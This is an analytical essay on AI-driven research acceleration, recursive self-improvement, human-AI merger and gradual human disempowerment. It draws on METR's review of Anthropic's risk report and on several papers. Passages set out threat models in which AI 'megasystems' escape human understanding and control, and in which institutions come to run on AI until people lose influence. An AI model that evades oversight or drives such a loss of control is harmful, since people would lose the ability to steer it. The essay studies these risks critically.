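Suppose progress is 1.9 times as fast as before. The extra speed is 0.9, and 80 per cent of that is 0.72, so AI would account for a rise from 1 to 1.72, and other causes for the rest. The next table repeats the calculation for METR's other figures.

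| Pace compared with before | Extra speed | Pace with AI's 80 per cent share alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.3 | 1.24 |
| 1.4 | 0.4 | 1.32 |
| 1.9 | 0.9 | 1.72 |
| 2.25 | 1.25 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.60 |

AI alone would double the pace only if the total pace reached 2.25 times the old rate. METR's central estimate is below that, but its range extends well above it.

The two findings also cover different dates, since Anthropic was describing the models it had in July. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public report with the private version that METR read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that it might plausibly have passed 2 overall. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version. "Not yet by a factor of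 2" was therefore a defensible description of the central estimate, but it gave readers little indication of how close the estimate was to 2.

The number matters because Anthropic treats a dramatic acceleration of its research as an early warning. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, giving her own reading of the report, said that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it.

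This seemed less likely a year earlier. In a survey for METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts gave a median chance of 20 per cent that AI progress would triple in speed by 2029, and forecasters with strong track records gave 8 per cent. Both groups were forecasting a different measure, the growth of effective compute, so METR's result doesn't show that they were wrong. But a threefold acceleration at one company is now at the edge of what METR considers plausible for 2026.

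### How strong the feedback is

AI can speed up research without setting off an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues model AI progress as a network of effects, in which better models lead to more research, which in turn leads to better models. Each effect has an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 per cent. Multiplying the elasticities around a loop gives the loop's strength.

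In a made-up example of a single loop, models that are 10 per cent better let a company do 5 per cent more research, which makes the next models 4 per cent better. Each round of improvement is 40 per cent as large as the one before, so the loop's strength is 0.4. An initial gain of 10 per cent leads to further gains of 4, 1.6 and 0.64 per cent, and so on. The gains shrink towards zero, and their total approaches 16.7 per cent, which is 1.67 times the initial gain.

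| Strength of the loop | Total effect of an initial gain |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 times |
| 0.2 | 1.25 times |
| 0.4 | 1.67 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.9 | 10 times |
| 1 or more | no limit |

The same multiplier applies to the long-run pace of progress. A loop with half the strength needed for runaway growth would double the pace, with no further acceleration. METR's finding could therefore be correct even if an explosion is a long way off. Gains in strength would have a larger effect near the runaway threshold, since going from 50% to 90% of it raises the multiplier from 2 to 10.

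Cunningham and colleagues conclude from a rough calculation with existing data that the feedback loops aren't yet strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration but seem to be getting stronger. In a note published by METR (2026), two of them call their parameter estimates "very loose" and a first draft. They are least sure how much algorithmic progress speeds up as models improve, which is the effect that matters most for self-improvement. They list many ways an acceleration could stall, including shortages of data and compute and AI that gets better only at research tasks. They don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

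Naam is more sceptical and thinks the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to cause an explosion. If he means strength as the table uses the term, the loop's current strength is 0.1 to 0.2, and AI is speeding up progress by only 11 to 25 per cent. This was a reasonable reading of the public data in September. It is hard to reconcile with METR's central estimate two months later, although it fits METR's lowest figure.

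His other arguments hold up better. Noahpinion lists them: AI automates only short pieces of the research process, diminishing returns mean that each gain in capability adds less speed, and further acceleration needs exponentially more compute and money. He also saw no sign that AI progress was speeding up. METR's report challenges this last claim, at least for one company, but doesn't address his point about money. Garicano and Imas, who found that progress is getting more expensive, accept that it has also accelerated.

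*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) explains that improvements can arrive more often even though each takes more work, because more contributors can work in parallel and build on one another's results. The paper therefore sets a stricter test for recursive self-improvement. Each system has to help build a successor that is better at making improvements, so that the next gain takes less work or the same resources produce a larger gain, and this has to continue from one system to the next. None of the published measurements shows successive systems doing this.

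### Whether AI research will go the way of mathematics

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects a sudden change because of what happened in mathematics. In 2023, AI models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. Patel says that by the autumn of 2026, AI had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions, in 88 hours. He argues that AI has gone from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years in every field where a computer can check the answers and an AI system can practise thousands of times. He thinks AI research has the same properties, because much of it consists of persistently trying ideas and combining ones from neighbouring fields, and the results are easy to check.

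Once AI matches the best human researchers, he expects each automated researcher to do about 50 times as much work in a week as a person does. This comes from working ten times as fast, day and night. (A week has 168 hours, so compared with a 40-hour working week, the figure would be 42.)

The comparison is good evidence against expecting AI's research ability to improve slowly just because it is poor now. This weakens Naam's point about short tasks, since a similar point about mathematics would have been true in 2023 but out of date three years later.

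But checking an idea takes far more computing in AI research than in mathematics. A computer can verify a formal proof with little computation, while testing an idea for training models may require training a large one. Researchers who think 50 times as fast don't get 50 times as many chips for these experiments. If the guesses by Redwood Research and the METR note still held for such large increases, making every researcher 50 times as productive would make progress five to nine times as fast. That would be a dramatic speedup, but the guesses concern much smaller increases and could be badly wrong here.

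The test by Kirgis and colleagues also suggests that only part of AI research is easy to check. A computer can check whether a program runs faster or a model scores higher, but it can't easily check whether an experiment answers a paper's research question. The agents failed at this kind of judgement. Patel could be right about the checkable part but wrong about research as a whole, unless the checkable part is enough.

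In a September 2026 paper, more than 20 researchers report that, under some tentative extrapolations, AI will automate months-long research projects by mid-2028, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame. Caution about these extrapolations seems right, because METR can't reliably measure performance on tasks longer than 16 hours.

### What the data say about r

In the growth equation, the strength of the software loop is the product of two numbers. The first, r, is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. The second is the percentage by which research effort rises when AI software improves by 1 per cent. This second number is small while people do most of the research, and it approaches 1 as AI takes over all the work, if compute for experiments isn't a bottleneck. So a loop that is too weak for an explosion today could become strong enough later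 without any change in r.

METR's central figures imply that AI has sped up AI progress by a factor of about 1.7, which corresponds to a strength of about 0.4 if the effect has settled. The value of r then depends on how much AI has added to research effort.

| Rise in research effort when software improves by 10 per cent | Implied r |
|---|---|
| 2.5 per cent | 1.6 |
| 4 per cent | 1.0 |
| 6 per cent | 0.7 |
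| 8 per cent | 0.5 |

The less AI has added to research so far, the higher r must be to explain a 1.7-fold speed-up. If Anthropic's employees really are 12 times as productive, that is a reason to think r is low, because an enormous increase in effort would have produced only a moderate increase in progress. If AI is still a modest help, as the work of Kirgis and colleagues suggests, r could be well above 1. Outsiders can't tell which row is closest to the truth.

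The effect has probably not settled yet, either. In the growth equation with no duplicated work, doubling research effort immediately doubles the pace of progress, whatever r is. If effort then stays the same while software doubles once more, the pace falls to 71 per cent of its new level when r is 2, but to 25 per cent when r is 0.5. Anthropic's faster pace is only about a year old, and the company was adding compute throughout, so some of the slowdown may not have appeared yet.

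METR saw no strong diminishing returns and no bottleneck that would prevent further progress within 12 months, which is some evidence for a higher r. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as more data came in, and it says it isn't confident in its current view. Anthropic also redacted the analysis. The rising costs that Garicano and Imas describe are weak evidence for a lower r.

The public data therefore fit an r somewhat below 1 about as well as an r somewhat above it, much like the estimates researchers made before these measurements existed. A better test would be to hold staff and computing power constant for a year and see whether the faster pace continued, but a company racing its rivals has little reason to try it.

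## The claim that humans and machines will merge into one intelligence

The Anthropic employees METR interviewed said AI was speeding up their research mainly by assisting them. Some writers expect the singularity to come about this way, with people and machines together forming one superhuman intelligence, which would not require any machine to outthink everyone by itself.

These writers disagree about what would merge. Vinge had in mind individuals and teams who work with better computers and networks. Kurzweil expects people to connect their brains to computers outside the body. Others think the merged intelligence would be society as a whole.

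### Intelligence amplification

Vinge counted every improvement in people's ability to find and share information as a gain over natural intelligence. In 1993 he already thought that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test. Some of the people who benefit from these improvements design computers and networks, so they can build better ones that help the next designers, all without a machine that thinks for itself.

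He considered this much easier than AI, because people already have working minds to build on, while AI researchers would first have to find out what a mind is and then construct one. He cited a possible precedent in the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith's speculation that life began as an addition to something more primitive, based on growing crystals. If Cairns-Smith was right, though, life later continued without the crystals, which makes the precedent less comforting than it looks.

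The argument about difficulty also looks weaker now. Engineers trained networks on huge amounts of human writing without finding out what a mind is. Much of that writing came from the internet, which was one of Vinge's own examples of amplification.

Most of Vinge's other examples were modest. He wanted programs that let a person steer a computer's search for solutions, art that combined a machine's graphics with an artist's taste, and office networks that made a team more capable than its members. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the original version of the essay, Vinge (1993) thought the internet might bring about the singularity before anything else on the list. Nearly all of these now exist, and none has clearly produced a superhuman intelligence.

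Chess shows how such a partnership can end. Vinge suggested letting teams of people and computers into tournaments. Organisers began doing so in 1998, and for some years a person with a chess program could beat the program alone. Programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little or nothing.

Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be a safer path than AI, but he concluded only that it might give people more options. He worried that amplified individuals would form "a rather sinister elite", since people evolved to treat competition as deadly, and he thought a machine designed from scratch might be more benign.

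### Brains connected to computers

Kurzweil expects that in the 2030s, once AI has reached the human level, tiny robots will enter the brain through its blood vessels and connect its outer layer, the neocortex, to computers in the cloud. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes his prediction that by 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence "a billion fold". He sees this as the next step in a long series that began with fire and the wheel and now includes phones and pacemakers.

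In Kurzweil's loop, the computers outside the head keep improving under the law of accelerating returns, and the minds they enlarge design still better computers. The brain itself stays much the same, so Kurzweil writes that the nonbiological part of our intelligence will "predominate". This is an understatement, because if the total grows a billionfold and the brain contributes as much as before, the brain supplies one part in a billion.

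Brain implants are still very far from merging humans and machines into one intelligence. In 2023, two research groups in California reported implants that turned paralysed people's attempts to speak into text at 62 and 78 words a minute, about half the speed of ordinary conversation. If a word carries about ten bits of information, 78 words a minute is 13 bits per second. In 1993, Vinge thought even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke victims.

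In 2026 these implants are mainly for people with paralysis or other serious conditions. They typically record from about a thousand electrodes at most, in a brain with tens of billions of neurons. Most carry signals only out of the brain, whereas the merger Kurzweil predicts also requires the cloud to send thoughts in. Cochlear implants do send signals inwards, but these convey only a rough version of sound.

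A faster connection to the brain may not help much. Vinge estimated that a link through the optic nerve could carry about a million bits per second. At ten bits a word, someone who reads 250 words a minute takes in only about 40 bits per second. People already have a very fast channel into the brain, but they are limited by how quickly they can understand what comes through it.

Kurzweil proposes adding computing power that does some of the understanding, but the brain would have to work closely with it. Vinge thought adding a fast new connection to an adult brain would be far harder than using an existing one. He suggested experiments on animal embryos, whose brains might grow around the electrodes. Sarosiek calls the breakthroughs that Kurzweil needs "purely speculative". Kurzweil's predicted date, in the 2030s, hasn't arrived yet, but his record of predictions about the body is poor.

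### Society as the merged intelligence

The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen (2013), in *Return to Eden?*, argues that superhuman intelligence will be spread across all people and their devices, which the internet connects into a "global brain", rather than belong to a single AI system. Heylighen's *Conceptions of a Global Brain* traces the idea back to before the internet, through theories of society as a living organism and plans for a universal network of knowledge, to writers such as Herbert Spencer and H. G. Wells.

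Veitas and Weinbaum (2014), in *A World of Views*, describe how such a system could reinforce itself. People form models of their surroundings and use them to change those surroundings. The changes create new problems, which require better models. For example, knowledge of crops allowed people to settle down, and settlements then needed ways to store food, forecast the weather and manage waste. Veitas and Weinbaum call the result an "intelligence expansion", which can be gradual or sudden. They also warn that the world can change faster than people's models of it. People then act on bad models and make the whole system unstable, so the loop could damage itself instead of speeding up.

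Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, apply the idea to language models. They think the usual picture of one mind improving itself is "almost certainly wrong", because earlier jumps in intelligence came from new kinds of social organisation. Language let each generation build on what the last one knew. Writing and bureaucracy let institutions do things that none of their members understood. A Sumerian scribe, for example, kept grain accounts with no idea what they did for the economy.

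The new loop starts with human culture, since developers train language models on what people have written. People and AI agents then work together in shifting groups that Evans and colleagues call "centaurs". One person might direct many agents, or one AI might serve many people. These groups need institutions, such as courts and markets with clear roles, so that huge numbers of people and agents can cooperate and check one another. The loop closes when developers train later models on what the groups write, build and decide.

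Each of these steps already happens to some extent, but Evans and colleagues don't estimate how strongly one leads to the next. Text that only repeats information from a model's training data won't make the next model much better. New knowledge has to come from sources such as laboratory experiments or products that customers reject, and these take time.

They also write that the intelligence explosion is, in a real sense, "already here". But they count language and writing as earlier explosions, and those spread over thousands of years. An explosion in their sense could happen without a singularity, so it would be a mistake to cite them as saying that runaway change has begun.

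A collective intelligence could still escape control. In lectures, the philosopher Susan Schneider (2024) argued that many people are already becoming nodes in a global brain. She worries that AI services from different companies could organise themselves into "megasystems" that nobody understands, and that methods for making a single AI safe wouldn't work on them. Evans and colleagues want institutions to prevent this, with some AI systems auditing others and people keeping a role throughout. But these institutions are only a proposal, and the loop could run without them.

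### The experiment on "societies of thought"

Evans and colleagues rely partly on an experiment with the chains of thought that reasoning models write before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) gave 8,262 problems in fields such as logic, mathematics and science to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to ordinary models for comparison. Evans and Agüera y Arcas also took part in this research. Another AI model then counted four signs of conversation in the chains of thought: questions followed by answers, changes of viewpoint, disagreements, and attempts to reconcile them.

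The reasoning models showed these signs much more often, even after Kim and colleagues adjusted for their longer chains of thought. For example, questions followed by answers were about 35 percentage points more common in DeepSeek-R1's chains than in those of DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model from the same family. The gap between QwQ-32B and its ordinary counterpart was 46 points.

To test whether conversation improves the answers, the researchers altered a much smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1. They strengthened a feature that becomes active at words like "Oh!" when a speaker is surprised, while the model worked on 1,024 arithmetic puzzles. Accuracy rose from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent, and the chains of thought became more conversational. Pushing the feature in the opposite direction lowered accuracy only slightly, to 23.8 per cent.

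They also trained a small model with rewards for correct answers in the right format. Its output came to include more self-questioning and disagreement with itself, although neither was rewarded. Models first trained on dialogues also learned faster than those first trained on monologues. After 150 training steps, for example, the small model Llama-3.2-3B reached 40 per cent accuracy with dialogues and about 18 per cent with monologues.

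This is good evidence that a conversational style can help small models solve puzzles. Evans and colleagues go further, saying this style "causally accounts" for the advantage of the large reasoning models, but Kim and colleagues didn't alter the large models. Also, if conversation explained most of the small model's success, suppressing it should have lowered accuracy by more than three points, unless the suppression was only partial.

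It is also unclear whether the benefit comes from anything social. Strengthening the feature also made the model check its results and backtrack more often, as a careful person does when working alone. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) describes the same model's reasoning in non-social terms, as four phases from defining the problem to the final answer.

Even if the social reading is right, the experiment doesn't show whether human societies become more intelligent when AI agents join them, because no groups of people took part. All the voices in a chain of thought come from one network, so they share its knowledge and its blind spots. People in a real group have different knowledge and goals, and they may hide what they know.

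### How fast a merged intelligence could improve

Suppose one round of improvement takes 100 days. Machines need 80 of them, and people need the other 20 to choose goals, check results and agree on what to do next. Suppose also that each round halves the time machines need for the next. The pace then depends on how the time people need changes.

| Round | People always need 20 days | People's time also halves |
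|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 days | 100 days |
| 2 | 60 days | 50 days |
| 3 | 40 days | 25 days |
| 5 | 25 days | 6.3 days |
| 10 | 20.2 days | 0.2 days |
| All rounds together | no finite total | 200 days |

If people always need 20 days for their part of each round, no round can be shorter than that, however fast the machines become. If every round also brings the same percentage gain, growth is at most exponential. Even so, a gain of 10 per cent every 20 days compounds to a nearly sixfold improvement in a year, which might be more than governments could keep up with.

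If people's time halves as well, infinitely many rounds fit into 200 days. But by the tenth round, people have 56 minutes to do what used to take them 20 days. They could only approve what the machines propose, so it would be odd to call the result a merger.

Evans and colleagues' numbers lead to the same difficulty. They say that people remain in the loop, but they also expect eight billion people to interact with trillions of AI agents. With one trillion agents, each person would have 125. Someone who supervised them for 40 hours a week could give each agent about 19 minutes a week. People could supervise groups of agents instead, but then they would know less about what each one was doing.

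Believers in merger reasonably reply that it speeds people up too. Someone with a capable AI assistant may be able to check in an hour what used to take a day. But this speedup is limited because the person still has to read and understand the result, or trust the assistant's summary, in which case the assistant has done the checking.

Kurzweil could answer that the machine part would be just as much "us" as the brain is. He compares a mind to a picture file, which is the same file on any disk. Sarosiek objects that experience depends on a living body and that a copied pattern would compute without experiencing anything. Vinge instead questioned whether a mind that had grown vastly greater could have any fellow feeling for the person it used to be.

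The pace of change doesn't depend on who is right about this. If the machine part does almost all the thinking, it must be capable of superhuman thought, which makes it the same kind of AI that an intelligence explosion requires. Kurzweil's merger is therefore not really a separate route to the singularity. Vinge's amplification depends less on AI, but it keeps people involved in the thinking, so it is still limited by how fast they think.

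### Whether people and AI do better together

A merger also needs people to contribute something. Researchers distinguish human augmentation, in which a person with AI does better than the person would alone, from human–AI synergy, in which the pair does better than either could alone. Augmentation is enough to make AI useful, but without synergy, the people in a merged intelligence either don't improve its performance or make it worse.

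*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone. A difference of 0.5 standard deviations means that the average score in one group is higher than about 69 per cent of the scores in the other.

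The result depended on which partner was stronger. When people were better than the AI, the team beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the team did 0.54 worse than the AI. One set of experiments in the analysis included both cases. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the team 69 per cent. In identifying birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the team 90 per cent.

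Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI. In the hotel test, if the errors of the people and the AI were independent, at least one of them would have judged 88 per cent of the reviews correctly. The team could therefore have done much better than the AI alone, but people often couldn't tell which of the two was right.

These experiments mostly used AI from before language models became common. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did 0.53 better than people alone. In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, the team did 0.35 worse than the better partner. The margins of error overlap with those from 2024, so this doesn't show that teams have got worse, but better AI hasn't fixed the problem.

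AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers for the new analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The analysis included only peer-reviewed experiments, and because peer review takes months, few of them can have used the strongest models of late 2026. Results varied widely between experiments.

Other studies sound more positive partly because they make an easier comparison. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* tested 667 people on reasoning problems and found that they did significantly better with AI, and that the weakest performers gained the most. But its main comparison is with people working alone, so the result is what Vaccaro calls augmentation.

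Synergy between people and machines does occur. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), a standard algorithm recommended how much stock to order, a language model revised the recommendation, and a person made the final decision. This combination scored about 10 per cent higher than the better of two alternatives, one without the person and one without the language model. The experiment covered only three patterns of demand, but the improvement over the stronger alternative was statistically strong.

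Better design might make such results more common. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) attributes the negative average reported in 2024 to experiments that paid too little attention to how people learn. This is plausible, since people will struggle to learn when to trust an AI if they never find out whether it was right. In the 2026 analysis, teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although these teams may have differed in other ways.

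But to contribute to a task, people need to be better than AI at some parts of it, and improvements in AI take those parts away. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) concludes that on decision tasks where AI is already stronger, human involvement has repeatedly made results worse unless the collaboration was carefully designed. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) raises the same problem for research, where scientists may reject an AI's correct suggestion because they don't understand it, or stop checking after a long run of correct ones.

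People still had such a part in AI research in the summer of 2026, since the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were poor at choosing experiments and interpreting the results. For now, a team that leaves this work to people should do better than people or AI alone. If AI learns to do it well, a company that cares only about speed will have little reason to keep people involved, and the merger would become ordinary automation.

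## How institutions come to depend on AI, and how societies push back

If most companies, ministries and publishers replace their staff with AI, society could become unable to run without AI and unable to steer it, even though replacing staff isn't a merger with AI in Vinge's or Kurzweil's sense. This version of the fusion thesis requires only many separate decisions to use AI because it is cheaper or better than a person, without brain implants or a superhuman machine.

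*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how humans could slowly lose influence as economies, states and cultures come to run on AI instead of people.

### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people for two reasons. People make them do so, by voting or by taking their money elsewhere, and institutions depend on human work. A government needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and a company needs staff. This need protects people even when they don't organise or vote, and AI could remove it.

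A company that keeps its staff while its rivals automate has higher costs, so even managers who would rather employ people end up replacing them. As wages shrink, people have less to spend, and companies produce more for other companies and governments. In culture, AI can write, compose and keep people company for almost nothing, and it can spread ideas whether or not they are good for the people who hear them. Government officials hand decisions to AI because it is faster and makes fewer mistakes.

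Change in one of these areas speeds up change in the others. Companies that profit from automation can pay for lobbying, which produces laws that favour more automation. People who spend their days with AI companions may see little wrong with AI officials. Kulveit and colleagues expect the result to be effectively irreversible, even if nobody plans it and most individual decisions are sensible.

The process could start before AI replaces anyone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, argues that people will first have to compete with teams of people and AI. These teams may get more done than people alone, but their work may reflect human values less well. Competition would still favour them, so influence could shift away from people who still have their jobs.

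### A state that no longer lives off its workers

Suppose a government raises 100 units of revenue a year, 80 from taxes on what people earn and spend and 20 from taxes on companies. AI then takes over most paid work, and the two shares swap.

| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from people | 80 | 20 |
| Revenue from companies | 20 | 80 |
| Loss if a tenth of the people stop work or leave | 8 | 2 |
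| Loss if a tenth of the companies leave | 2 | 8 |

A general strike threatens a government's budget more than a walkout by companies does, but automation reverses this. A minister who thinks only about money will then respond to companies before workers.

Public services lose their financial justification too. Suppose a training course costs the state 1 unit and raises a worker's lifetime earnings by 5, of which the state collects 30 per cent in tax. The state gets back 1.5, so the course pays for itself even if nobody in government cares about the worker. If AI cuts the gain in earnings to 2, the state gets back only 0.6 and will keep funding the course only if voters insist on it.

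Voters can still make demands through elections, but their votes achieve less and less. They may now get their news from AI systems owned by the companies that pay most of the taxes, and those companies can threaten to move abroad. If people protest in the streets, the government has AI for surveillance and policing and no longer depends on officers who might refuse an order.

Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which live off income such as oil revenue instead of their citizens' work. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, makes the same comparison but overstates it by claiming that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments spend a lot on their citizens. Those two countries show that a state with its own income can keep people comfortable without giving them much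 say in government.

Norway also earns a great deal from oil and is one of the world's most democratic countries. It was already a democracy when it found the oil, and most Norwegians still work and pay taxes. So the comparison supports a tendency rather than a law, and it suggests that the order of events matters. The paper on AI taxes similarly argues that governments should pass such a tax before they lose the incentive to.

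### The feedback that resists

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks these scenarios leave out society's ability to push back effectively. He examines Kulveit and colleagues' account and one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller harms from AI pile up until society collapses. Both include a lot of feedback, but in his reading all of it makes things worse, and strikes, laws and machine-breaking have no lasting effect.

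Leaving out this pushback can greatly exaggerate the outcome. Suppose each step of automation leads to another step 80 per cent as large. The total change is then five times the first step, by the same arithmetic as for AI research. If protest and regulation reduce the 80 per cent to 50, the total is only twice the first step. Both percentages are made up, and nobody has measured either kind of feedback for AI and society.

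Jedlička takes his mechanisms from sociology, economics and psychology. One is mobilisation, in which people act on what they believe about a technology. Whether the public blames AI for redundancies therefore matters more than whether AI caused them. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, screenwriters went on strike for rules on AI, and some activists have gone on hunger strike or tried to spoil AI training data. Jedlička points out that AI threatens highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier victims of automation. He also expects an opposing bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and investments depend on AI.

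The psychological counterpart is reactance, the motivation to regain a valued freedom that someone seems to be taking away. An AI system that tells people what to do, or watches whether they do it, could provoke reactance, but it could also win their affection. Jedlička cites a study in which children formed strong bonds within days with robots that couldn't speak. He therefore expects AI in the home to produce both resistance and loyalty, and political conflict between the two.

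Another mechanism is lock-in, where an early choice becomes hard to reverse because so much else depends on it. Lock-in can strengthen the drift as easily as resist it. Jedlička argues that people make these early choices. Britain settled its railway "gauge war" with an Act of Parliament in 1846, and the standard gauge spread in the United States partly because the Union won the Civil War. Decisions about whether AI models are open or closed, and which rules they follow, could shape later systems in the same way.

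Countries will also differ. The European Union has strong protections for workers, the Chinese Communist Party controls both companies and public debate, and the United States has mostly relied on voluntary rules. Jedlička thinks AI will therefore spread at different speeds and in different forms, so a single worldwide loss of human influence is unlikely. That holds only if competition between countries is not fierce enough to force the slower ones to speed up.

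Jedlička is right that a scenario without opposition is implausible, but he is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues. They propose countermeasures, such as tracking how much influence people still have and taxing AI revenue, and they assume that resistance will stop working, not that people will be content. In the table, the government loses 8 units from a strike by a tenth of the people before automation and 2 afterwards. So the main disagreement is about timing. Jedlička's mechanisms could be strong enough if people resist while institutions still need them, but people who wait until the harm is obvious may have little left to bargain with.

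His historical cases don't settle this. By his own account, the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and power looms and threshing machines spread anyway. The printing press helped cause the Reformation and perhaps the Thirty Years' War, but Europe went on printing. These cases show that technology can cause conflict and that conflict can change who benefits from it, but they are poor examples of a society deciding to do without a technology.

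### The social singularity

Jedlička thinks social upheaval could come before a technological singularity, though most writers assume it would come after. He defines a "social singularity" as a break in how society behaves that people cause because they expect the technological one or believe it has already begun. The reaction must be strong enough to change how companies develop AI or how governments control it, so protest or delay alone does not count.

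Belief in the singularity could help bring it about, if investors and governments put large sums into AI because they are sure it will transform everything. A bank run works in a similar way. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound beforehand. Belief in the singularity could also prevent it, if frightened people force their governments to stop the research. Jedlička allows for both outcomes, and for a third in which people warn of the danger and everyone ignores them. A failed revolt might even entrench the companies it was aimed at.

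This is a serious problem for unconditional inevitability. If people's response to the forecast changes the outcome, then whether the forecast comes true depends on what they do. Conditional inevitability avoids this problem because its defenders allow that people may try to stop AI, and predict that those attempts will fail.

The idea is hard to test as a forecast, though. Jedlička doesn't specify how large a reaction has to be to count as a break, so people could argue about whether a social singularity had occurred, just as they argue about the technological one. He also accepts that events might follow the gradual scenarios for years before unrest breaks out without apparent warning, so twenty quiet years would fit both his account and that of Kulveit and colleagues. He rightly presents his mechanisms as a way to imagine more possible futures, not as a predictive model.

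### Why adoption may be slow

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that society will change as quickly as AI does. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call AI "normal" because they see it as comparable to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but didn't behave like a separate species.

On their account, which Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* summarises, an advance has to pass through four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people and businesses start using them, and finally organisations, laws and customs adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit. A company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but a hospital still has to retrain its staff, rewrite its procedures and work out who is liable for mistakes. Narayanan expects the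 whole process to take decades, as he explains in Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that people who think AI is already spreading faster than any earlier technology confuse deployment with diffusion, or having access to AI with using it for something that matters. Almost a year after ChatGPT's first reasoning models came out, fewer than 1 per cent of its users chose them on any given day. In a survey, most American doctors said they used AI, but that included dictation software. Only 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 per cent a year earlier.

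They also answer Scott Alexander, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, who was surprised that they said so little about recursive self-improvement. They reply that the main obstacles lie outside the AI system, so an AI can't remove them by redesigning itself. Governments would still have to pass laws and reorganise ministries, however good the model was. But in a footnote they admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement happens.

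That admission has become more prominent. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to a machine-learning conference, Narayanan (2026) says the framework is correct "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. He still denies that any laboratory achievement could suddenly put everyone out of work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announce a new research organisation that will study both the spread of AI and the prospects of recursive self-improvement. They still believe that human and organisational change will set the pace, and they now stress that institutions need serious reform to keep up.

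Some critics accept that AI will spread slowly but reject the conclusion that it is a normal technology. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that a transformation can take decades and still be unlike any that came before. This good objection shows why the normal-technology argument is stronger against an overnight singularity than against gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues' argument for gradual disempowerment doesn't require AI to spread quickly. A state could take forty years to stop depending on its workers and still leave them disempowered.

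Slow adoption does give people time to notice the change and respond while they still have leverage. Narayanan and Kapoor emphasize this. They regard their essay as a recommendation as well as a forecast, since people can shape AI's effects at every stage between the laboratory and everyday life. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, Watters (2026) objects to that label from the perspective of people who would rather refuse AI than adapt to it.

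### What the adoption figures show

About 40 per cent of American adults use generative AI, but it assists with only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all US working hours, according to Narayanan's slides for a World Bank talk, also called *AI as Normal Technology*. That averages between 12 and 84 minutes per worker in a 40-hour week. The share of people who use AI is therefore a poor guide to how much of the country's work involves it.

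The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they use AI. A simple share of businesses counts a corner shop and a national bank equally, and doesn't show how much either uses AI. A short run of such figures is also a poor basis for a forecast. Suppose the share has risen from 16 to 20 per cent in a year. It would reach half of all businesses in another seven and a half years if it kept rising by four percentage points a year, but in about four if it kept growing by a quarter each year.

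Heavy use of AI can also bring modest results. Narayanan and Kapoor often find that AI takes on parts of a job that are not the bottleneck. Suppose AI lets a company's programmers write code three times as fast, but testing and approval take as long as before. If writing code was 40 per cent of the work behind each release, the company can release software only about 36 per cent more often.

Narayanan's two figures support the view that AI use in America is widespread but still shallow. But they are averages, and they don't show how quickly use is deepening or whether it is already much deeper in some industries.

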